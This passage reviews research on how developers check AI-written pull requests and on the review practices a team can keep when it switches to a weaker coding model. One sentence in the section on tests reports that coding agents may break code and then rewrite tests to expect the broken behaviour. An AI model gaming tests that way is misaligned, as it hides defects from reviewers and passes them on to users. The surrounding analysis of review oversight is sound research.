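Surveys can reveal checks that reviewers make without leaving a comment. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes the same recruitment and sample figures, so the two papers appear to report different questions from one survey, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

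| Reviewers' answers | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
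| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Would probably accept a refactor that passes its tests, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Among the eight types of change in the survey, the gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. This may be because existing tests can miss a hidden change in behaviour. The gap was much smaller for security-sensitive code (8.4% against 5.4%), which few people would accept without an explanation, whoever wrote it.

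In the survey, 61.1% of respondents said they need more evidence before approving AI-written code. But they reported using about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-written code (2.9 on average) as in human-written code (3.0). For AI-written code, they mostly replaced trust in the author's reasoning with tests and their own checks. They also ranked running the code higher among the activities that take up review time for AI-written code, but the ranking doesn't measure whether total review time went up.

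Many reviewers said they filter AI-written changes before reading them. Two-thirds want the tests to pass first, and 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague AI-written description. Only 19% set the same requirements for starting a review whoever wrote the code. One respondent used to skim routine code and new tests but now checks them especially closely, because AI-written tests can look thorough while missing important cases.

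When asked what affects their initial trust, 57.5% of respondents chose the expertise of the person who prompted the AI tool, while only 32.3% chose the tool's reputation. If a colleague with a good record switches from Opus to Haiku, many reviewers might therefore start with the same trust as before. But the question was about tools in general, so reviewers might react more strongly to the name of a model they know to be weak.

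### Experiments that changed only the label

In daily work, AI-written and human-written changes differ in more than authorship. Experiments can isolate the effect of believed authorship by showing people the same code with different labels. In the largest, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Rahman and colleagues report that the revisions were labelled as written by AI or by a person and that the code varied in complexity. Some of the revisions were wrong, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a test with planted defects.

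The label had no statistically supported effect on developers' decisions, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. If this also holds when teams switch models, telling reviewers that a weaker model wrote the code may do little by itself to change their decisions. The weaker model's errors would do the most harm in complex code, where reviewers already miss more of them.

Smaller studies did find an effect. In a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, participants were poor at recognising AI-written code on their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that those who knew the code's origin searched and verified more and were better at repairing it. However, they were asked to repair code rather than approve it, which may have made them more inclined to look for faults. Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity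 of 37 students and found that they accepted slightly fewer changes when the changes were labelled as machine-written. The label referred to an automated repair tool that predates today's language models.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with one fix by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both fixes passed the relevant tests. Participants chose the fix they thought was better. They were then told, falsely, that a person had written one and an AI the other, and were allowed to change their choice.

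Some participants switched to the fix with the human label. A few of them said the label was the reason, but most didn't mention it in their explanations. The researchers varied whether the fix a participant had already chosen got the human or the AI label, so they could separate a preference for human work from a general tendency to reconsider when asked. The experiment can't show whether people check a weaker model's code more closely, because participants never learned that two models were involved, and it measured which fix they preferred, not whether they found defects.

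### Why stated strictness and recorded behaviour may differ

Most reviewers in the survey said they demand more of AI-written code, but in the GitHub records, people comment on it no more often than on human-written code. Both can be true because some of the checks reviewers said they do more of, such as running the program on their own computer or reading its tests, leave no record on the pull request page. The two sources also cover different people. The survey team emailed roughly 3,900 developers and advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. People with strong views on AI-written code were probably more likely to answer, whereas the GitHub data include projects whose maintainers have no particular interest in the subject.

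The survey's design could also have exaggerated the contrast. Each question about human-written code appeared on the same page as its AI counterpart and always came first, which encourages people to look for a difference. In the question about accepting changes without explanation, only the AI version specified a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat those gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

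Workload is another likely reason. In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. If the number of pull requests rises by half and a team spends the same time on review, each one gets a third less time. Reviewers may intend to be strict and still approve quickly at the end of a long queue.

Other studies of AI coding tools also suggest that being wary of AI-written code doesn't always lead people to check it more. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) summarises data from more than 26,000 users of JetBrains programming software. Users with AI tools ran their code less often per hour than those without. However, they were writing code rather than reviewing it, and developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. In interviews, 27 software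 professionals said they distrusted the security of AI-written code but rarely found security problems in it. The code may have been safe, or they may have missed the problems.

The experiment by Singh and colleagues is probably a better guide to individual decisions than the survey, because it recorded what developers accepted. It suggests that reviewers overstate how much AI authorship changes their decisions. But the participants reviewed short revisions, with no project to protect and no colleague to question, so real reviewers may be stricter with AI-written code. Even if they are, they may still treat every model's code alike.

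### Trust after good and bad experiences

A one-time survey can't show whether trust rises and falls with a model's performance. In the IBM review by Vukovic and colleagues, developers' trust in AI coding tools rose after good experiences but didn't change significantly after bad ones. If reviewers respond the same way, a strong model would raise their trust, and a weaker model's mistakes after a downgrade would not bring it back down.

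For the original study, *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*, Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 developers and observed 10 at work. About half the people in each part were students. The study's abstract doesn't mention the finding. Vukovic and colleagues include it in a table that they drafted with two AI models and then checked by hand, so the table's wording may be less precise than the original.

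With so few people, a non-significant result is also weak evidence that bad experiences had no effect. A before-and-after comparison of ten people is likely to detect a change only if it is very large, about one standard deviation. Even with 29 people, the change would have to be about half a standard deviation.

The developers accepted 82% of the suggestions at first, but only 52% remained in the final code, which shows that they noticed some bad ones. However, people can reject a bad suggestion without trusting the tool less, as the chatbot experiments without feedback showed.

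Vukovic and colleagues also summarise a study by Butler and colleagues of 106 professional developers. After regularly using GitHub Copilot, the developers found AI coding assistants more useful and enjoyable, but their views on whether the tools were trustworthy hadn't changed. People may therefore come to enjoy working with a model more without expecting it to make fewer mistakes.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that trust can fall with experience. After a lecture introducing Copilot, 49.3% of students trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. Decreases became more common after a longer project. Among the students whose trust had risen at first, 48.6% then trusted it even more and 40.0% trusted it less. The percentages imply a sample of about 71 students. Extended use may have exposed faults that a short exercise didn't, and a reviewer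 might similarly need several weeks with a new model to find its weak points.

In the survey, people who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust between human-written and AI-written code, but the link was weak and of borderline significance. It also can't establish whether experience raises trust, since people who trust AI may agree to review more of its work.

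None of these studies followed developers from a strong model to a weak one. They show that trust can rise, fall or stay the same while developers use one tool, so it is risky to predict a team's reaction from general attitudes to AI.

### The missing before-and-after comparison

Researchers could use GitHub to test the effect of switching models much more directly. They would find repositories where developers switched models and compare how the same reviewers handled pull requests before and after. Comparing reviewers with their own earlier behaviour makes differences in skill and habit between people matter less. Similar repositories that didn't switch would serve as the comparison group.

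| Data needed | What it would show | Available on GitHub? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and effort setting for each change | Which changes the switch affected | Rarely |
| Reviewer's account | How the same person behaved before and after | Usually |
| Whether the reviewer knew the model | Reactions to announced and unannounced switches | Rarely |
| Reading time and checks run | Scrutiny | Mostly missing, apart from automated tests |
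| Size and type of change | Whether the work was comparable | Partly |
| Later fixes traced to the change | Defects that reviewers missed | Partly, with careful analysis |

Comments would become more useful in combination with later fixes. A researcher could identify the defects that reviewers pointed out and calculate the share they caught:

share caught = defects caught in review ÷ (defects caught in review + defects found later)

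In the invented example, light review of 100 changes from the weak model catches 8 defects and misses 12, so the true share caught is 40%. If half the missed defects come to light later, the estimated share is 8 ÷ (8 + 6), or 57%. For the strong model, with 2 defects caught and 3 missed, the estimate is 2 ÷ (2 + 1.5), which is also 57%. Both estimates are too high, but they correctly show that reviewers caught the same share of defects before and after the switch. If reviewers had moved to close review, the estimate would have risen to 89%.

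The method fails if missed defects are discovered more often for one model than for the other. A higher share could also mean that the weaker model's mistakes were more obvious, so the researcher would still want reading times and records of the checks.

Most pull requests don't record which model was used, which is the main obstacle to comparing how people review different models' work. AIDev identifies the coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex, Devin or Copilot, but one agent can run several models. Duma and colleagues don't break down their review figures even by agent. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Watanabe and colleagues found systematic differences in how agents describe their changes, and the descriptions were linked to how reviewers engaged. A difference in review between two agents could therefore come from their writing style rather than the quality of their code.

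Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable 5 forced its users to switch models on a known date, which is nearly ideal for a before-and-after comparison. But a pull request labelled only "Claude Code" could have come from Fable, Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, so researchers can't tell which pull requests the suspension affected.

Mixing Claude Code changes from different models together would hide most of the effect of a switch. Suppose the switch doubled the share of merged changes that need a fix within 30 days, from the 4.5% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured to 9%. If the model were recorded, a researcher would need about 480 changes on each side of the switch for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it were not recorded and Fable had written only one in five of the changes, the overall rate would rise to just 5.4%, and the researcher would need about 9,100 on each side. In either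 case, the result would show only that more defects escaped, not whether reviewers had changed how closely they looked.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) includes an invented example of a record that would solve the identification problem. It links a single commit to the developer's prompt, the programming tool Cursor, the agent that ran in it and an exact version of Opus 4.8. A pull request can contain many commits, so keeping a record for each one could also show where one model took over from another.

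Companies may not need to wait for GitHub projects to adopt such records. A company with request logs like Databricks' could try to match them to its pull requests and compare how its reviewers work before and after a model switch. But it would have to hide the model's name from some reviewers, because seeing the name could change how closely they look.

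## Review rules that do not depend on the reviewer's trust

A team about to move to a cheaper model has to act before researchers establish how its reviewers will react. It can set review rules that work even if nobody notices the change. Most proposals so far try instead to make the reviewer's trust more accurate.

### A review tool built around trust

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal. It is a design study by Lund University and JetBrains, which sells programming tools. In the first workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down 64 problems with reviewing AI-written changes that span several files. They grouped the problems and voted on their seriousness, and trust problems got 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". An agent presents risky and routine code with the same confidence, so reviewers don't know which code needs the closest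 attention and may end up reading every line.

Seven of the 17 came back to design a remedy, a workflow with three levels.

| Level | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Overview | Diagrams of the change, a guided explanation of it, and the tokens the model spent on each part |
| File analysis | Risk marks for each file and line, a second model's verdict shown as traffic lights, and limits on what the agent may do |
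| Code snippets | The change split into chunks, each linked to the prompt and reasoning behind it |

A chunk is the smallest set of edits that must go in together for the code to compile and pass its tests. The risk marks come from the project's history, and a line that developers have rarely touched counts as riskier than one they change often. These marks stay the same whichever model wrote the code. The guided explanation and the second model's verdict, which the participants called the "judge", come from AI models and could get worse after a switch to weaker ones.

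The researchers then built a prototype and showed practitioners an animation of it in an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code is trustworthy. About a third had attended the workshops, so some were rating their own ideas.

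Expected effort doesn't measure how many defects reviewers find. No respondent reviewed a change with the tool, and Heander and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any effect on reviewers' behaviour or results. Even if the tool did save effort, reviewers might be going straight to the risky lines, or they might be skipping everything with a green light. Skipping would let more defects through after a switch to a weaker model.

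In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 48 participants a tool called Gherald, which shows the code author's experience and the past changes and bugs in each file and method. People with the tool judged the riskiness of changes better and found more of the known defects, though they weren't significantly faster. This is the best evidence that risk marks can help. But an author's experience means little when the author is an AI agent. The two designs can also disagree, since a file that developers edit every week and often break would look safe under the workshop's rule but risky in Gherald.

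### Showing how sure the model is

Many survey respondents also wanted each chunk coloured by the model's confidence. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, shows how much depends on whether that confidence is accurate. In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

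People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the confidence label fitted the advice (high confidence and right, or low confidence and wrong), but by only 2 points when it didn't. People tended to accept advice labelled high confidence and dismiss advice labelled low confidence, whether or not it was right.

The 20-point difference overstates what a real confidence score could do, because an accurate label in effect revealed whether the answer was right. A well-calibrated model that is 80% sure is still wrong one time in five. Everyone had labels, so the experiment shows that accurate labels beat misleading ones but not that they beat having none. The accurate and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

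Switching models could make an accurate label misleading. Suppose changes labeled "high confidence" are right 95% of the time with a strong model and 80% of the time with a weak one. After the downgrade, the reviewer sees the same label, but four times as many of the labeled changes are wrong. Someone would have to recheck the label's accuracy for every model and effort setting.

Telling people that an AI's stated confidence was wrong didn't improve their decisions in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments with 126 people each, participants guessed which of three American cities a photo showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand whether the AI was overconfident,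 underconfident or accurate. People also learned whether their final answer was right after each of ten practice photos, and then saw how accurate they and the AI had been over the whole practice. The table shows the groups with the overconfident AI.

| | No help | Warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
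| Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning reduced one error and increased the other, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People with the well-calibrated AI gained about 12 points in both experiments. People who got the warning also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as the ones everyone else received.

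The warning's wording may have contributed to the overreaction, because its example was an AI that claims 90% but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. A notice that a "less capable model" has taken over, with no figure, could also make reviewers overreact, just as the word "updated" made people too trusting in an earlier experiment.

### A label on every change

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labeling the code's origin where people review changes, though the label doesn't check whether the code is right. Reviewers can't reliably recognize AI-written code by looking at it, so without a label they spend attention guessing and give extra scrutiny only to code that looks machine-made.

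In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labeling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers marked some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, with its version number and the prompt. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

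The label made people look at a six-line passage for about 5 seconds longer (33% more) and at a more complex 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer (60% more). Their eyes still moved in steps of the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as no increase in thoroughness. That is debatable, since someone can reread a passage in equally small steps and understand it better. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them. The label also highlighted the passage on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes by itself.

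People also drew different conclusions from the same label. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code and said he paid it little attention unless he had extra time. Less trusting participants searched AI-written code for logical errors. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in the label to understand the code or to check that it did what the developer had asked. The prompt might therefore help reviewers more than the tool's name does.

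Spending longer on code may not change a reviewer's decision. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026) found no supported effect of provenance labels on decisions, and no evidence that the labels mattered more for complex code. None of the labels told reviewers that a weaker model had replaced a stronger one, which could be more informative than "AI".

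*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also raises two practical problems with labels. Reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change, and a label that disappears when the team merges the code leaves an incomplete history. A label that names the model should stay more informative because it varies from one change to the next. If it remains after the merge, the team can use it to trace a later bug to the right model, even if nobody read it during review.

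The Linux kernel shows how hard it can be to keep a record of which model was used. Its *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. That would distinguish Opus from Haiku, but not high effort from low. In March, Van Assche (2026, *docs*) objected that the kernel's patch-checking program flagged the new line. In July, Brauner (*coding-assistants*) proposed replacing the name and version with "LLM", and Corbet (*coding-assistants*) signed off a patch with the same change. With the shorter label, a reviewer would know that AI had helped but not which tier of model.

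### Review depth set by possible damage

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the model: "Tier by risk, not by author." A configuration change gets an automatic check for common errors and a quick look from a person. A change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a person who owns that system, and a security check. The minimum level of review depends only on what could go wrong, so it stays the same even if the team is moved to a weaker model without being told.

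Switching to a weaker model makes defects more likely but doesn't change how much damage a defect in a given part of the system could do, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the switch can still judge the possible damage correctly. A fixed minimum level of review limits the harm from the switch but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier invented example, close review misses 1 defect per 100 changes from the strong model and 4 from the weak one. A team might therefore add a second reviewer for its most dangerous code whenever it uses a weaker model, but it would need to know when a weaker model is in use.

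Nobody has compared teams with and without such a minimum, and busy teams may not keep to it. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams used more AI, merges with no review rose by 31%, and teams with disciplined practices did no better than others. A team can make its software block a merge until someone approves it, but the software can't check whether that person read the code.

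The rule also relies on somebody recognising dangerous changes in advance, and the date-format fix that alters interest payments would probably get only a glance. Automated prediction may not help much. Yu and colleagues tried a leading defect predictor on two open-source projects. Only 49% of the changes it flagged were defective in one project and 30% in the other, and it missed more than 80% of the defective changes in both. (The paper's introduction gives different precision figures, which match the recall column of its results table.) A cruder rule, such as close review for every change to the billing folder, at least doesn't depend on how the developer describes the task.

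### Planted defects

Because labels and minimum review depths don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, a team can add known defects to some changes, send those changes through ordinary review, and record which defects the reviewers catch. The team then removes any missed defects before merging. Yu and colleagues used known defects to grade reviewers in their experiment.

The result also helps a team estimate how many real defects it has:

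real defects present ≈ real defects found ÷ share of planted defects caught

Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted defects, or 40%, and find 8 real ones in 100 changes. At that rate, the changes contained about 20 real defects, and about 12 escaped. Without the planted defects, the team couldn't tell whether finding few defects meant the model was good or reviewers weren't looking. The team could also compare the share of planted defects caught before and after a switch to see whether scrutiny had changed.

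Twenty planted defects allow only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 22% to 61%, so the 100 changes could have contained from 13 to 37 real defects. Allowing for chance in how many real defects the reviewers found would widen that range.

A more serious problem is that people plant only the defects they think of. Reviewers may spot a reversed comparison but miss that the model misunderstood the task. If a weaker model misunderstands more often, the estimate will be too optimistic when the team most needs it. Reusing defects that escaped review would be more realistic, but they come from older models. Planting defects also takes reviewers' time, may annoy them, and creates a small risk that a planted defect reaches users. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully, which is welcome but makes the result less typical of their usual work.

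### Full inspection of a random sample

Planted defects measure how well the reviewers work. To measure the model, the team picks changes at random after each switch and inspects them completely, running the code and trying unusual inputs, however good the changes look. The selection is random because reviewers left to choose would inspect the changes that already seemed suspicious.

The number of changes to inspect depends on the old defect rate p₀ and the higher rate p₁ that the team wants to detect:

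n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a rise. The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate hasn't risen, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the formula gives (0.359 + 0.301) ÷ 0.10 = 6.59, which squares to 43.4, so the team needs 44 changes. The team would raise the alarm if at least five of them were defective.

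The formula uses the normal curve, which is an approximation. Calculated exactly, the five-defect rule detects the rise 81% of the time and gives a false alarm 6.7% of the time. Keeping false alarms under 5% requires 52 changes and a threshold of six defects.

Smaller rises are much harder to detect. The table uses the normal approximation and assumes, as before, that a close review takes 20 minutes, though a full inspection could take longer.

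| Rise in the defective share | Changes to inspect | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 22 | 7 hours |
| 5% to 15% | 44 | 15 hours |
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 50 hours |
| 5% to 7% | 822 | 274 hours |

A rise in the defect rate from 5% to 10% would matter to most teams, but one person would need more than a working week to detect it. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the team knows its old rate and that inspectors find every defect. If inspectors find only 80% of defects, the team must inspect 56 changes instead of 44 to detect the rise to 15%. If it also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, it needs about 111 changes from each model.

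A team that switches every week may never finish a sample. Suppose it merges 20 changes a week and alternates between a strong and a weak model. Even if it inspects all 20 changes from its first week with the weak model and treats three or more defects as an alarm, it has only a 60% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate to 15%, and a 7.5% chance of a false alarm. It would not reach 44 changes until its third week with that model, the fifth week overall.

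Pooling the weeks works only if each change has a reliable label and the model behind the name stays the same. Claude Code users in the spring would have pooled several different effort settings and faults under one name. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A team that ran a test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate would expect two or three false alarms a year even if no model ever got worse.

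A larger team can finish the sample in time, but the sample doesn't protect the rest of its work. Suppose the team merges 200 changes in the week after a downgrade and fully inspects 44. At a 15% defect rate, the other 156 contain about 23 defective changes, and light review that catches 40% would let about 14 of them through. The team can stop sampling early once it finds the fifth defect, which takes 33 changes on average at that rate. If it plans the switch, it can run the new model on old tasks and inspect the results before anyone depends on them. An outage leaves no time for that, so inspecting every important change until the better model returns may make more sense than sampling.

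### Tests and automated reviewers as the main check

Another view is that human scrutiny shouldn't have to vary, because tests and AI reviewers should do most of the checking. Osmani argues that agents now write too much code for people to read every line, so people should decide whether a change is worth making, examine the dangerous parts and audit samples of the rest. He reports that AI review at Anthropic raised the share of pull requests with a substantive review from 16% to 54%. His most extreme example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading the code and relies on detailed plans written beforehand and an automated check before each merge.

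This approach helps during a downgrade because a fixed set of tests holds Haiku's code to the same standard as Fable's, even if nobody notices that the model changed. People were so poor at noticing a switch between face recognition models that it seems unwise to make a team's safety depend on noticing one. For a solo developer whose software has no users yet, good tests and an AI reviewer may well be enough.

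But tests miss errors too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, grades AI-written fixes with tests that people have screened for fairness. Other researchers wrote stronger tests, and about 20% of the top 30 agents' fixes that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Agents can also weaken tests. Osmani warns that an agent may break something and then rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour, so he advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

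AI reviewers catch some of the errors that tests miss, but how many they catch depends on the model. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 AI-written patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' stricter standard. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

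| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |

A team can downgrade its reviewer as well as its coder, and may not notice. When Opus reviewed at low effort instead of high, it let 12 more wrong patches through but rejected the same number of correct ones, two. Developers complain when a reviewer blocks good code, so they would have had no new reason to complain. Similarly, Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers mark under 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

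When a team switches to weaker models for both writing and reviewing changes, the effects multiply. Suppose 5 in 100 of a strong model's changes are still wrong after passing the tests, compared with 20 in 100 of a weak model's. If Opus reviews them at high effort, about 2 of the strong model's 5 errors get through, compared with about 9 of the weak model's 20. If Haiku reviews the weak model's changes at low effort instead, about 16 of the 20 errors get through.

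These acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they are. An AI model checked the 55 wrong patches and judged that the original request clearly required the behaviour in the failed test in 6 cases and didn't require it in 32. Without those 32, the improvement from low to high effort no longer met the researchers' statistical threshold for any of the models. Opus also seemed to remember many of the official Django fixes from training, and it accepted wrong patches more often in reviews that drew on such memories (71% against 46%). It might do better or worse on a company's private code. Shen and Zhang are affiliated with Trust My Bot, software for running coding agents that puts every change through this kind of AI review, though their results don't make a strong case for it.

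Given the costs, a simple precaution is to downgrade the model that writes the code but keep the best one for review. At $100 an hour, 12 cents pays for about four seconds of a person's time. An outage or usage limit could still take away both models if they come from one provider, so a reviewer from a second provider would be safer and might also notice different things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places, and 93% of those places were flagged by only one of the four. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how many extra bugs the additional tools found.

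Planted defects also suit an automated reviewer better than a human one, who may resent being tested. A team can keep a private set of changes that it knows to be right or wrong and rerun the reviewer on all of them whenever its model, effort setting or instructions change. At the prices in this experiment, 90 such reviews by Opus at high effort cost about $11.
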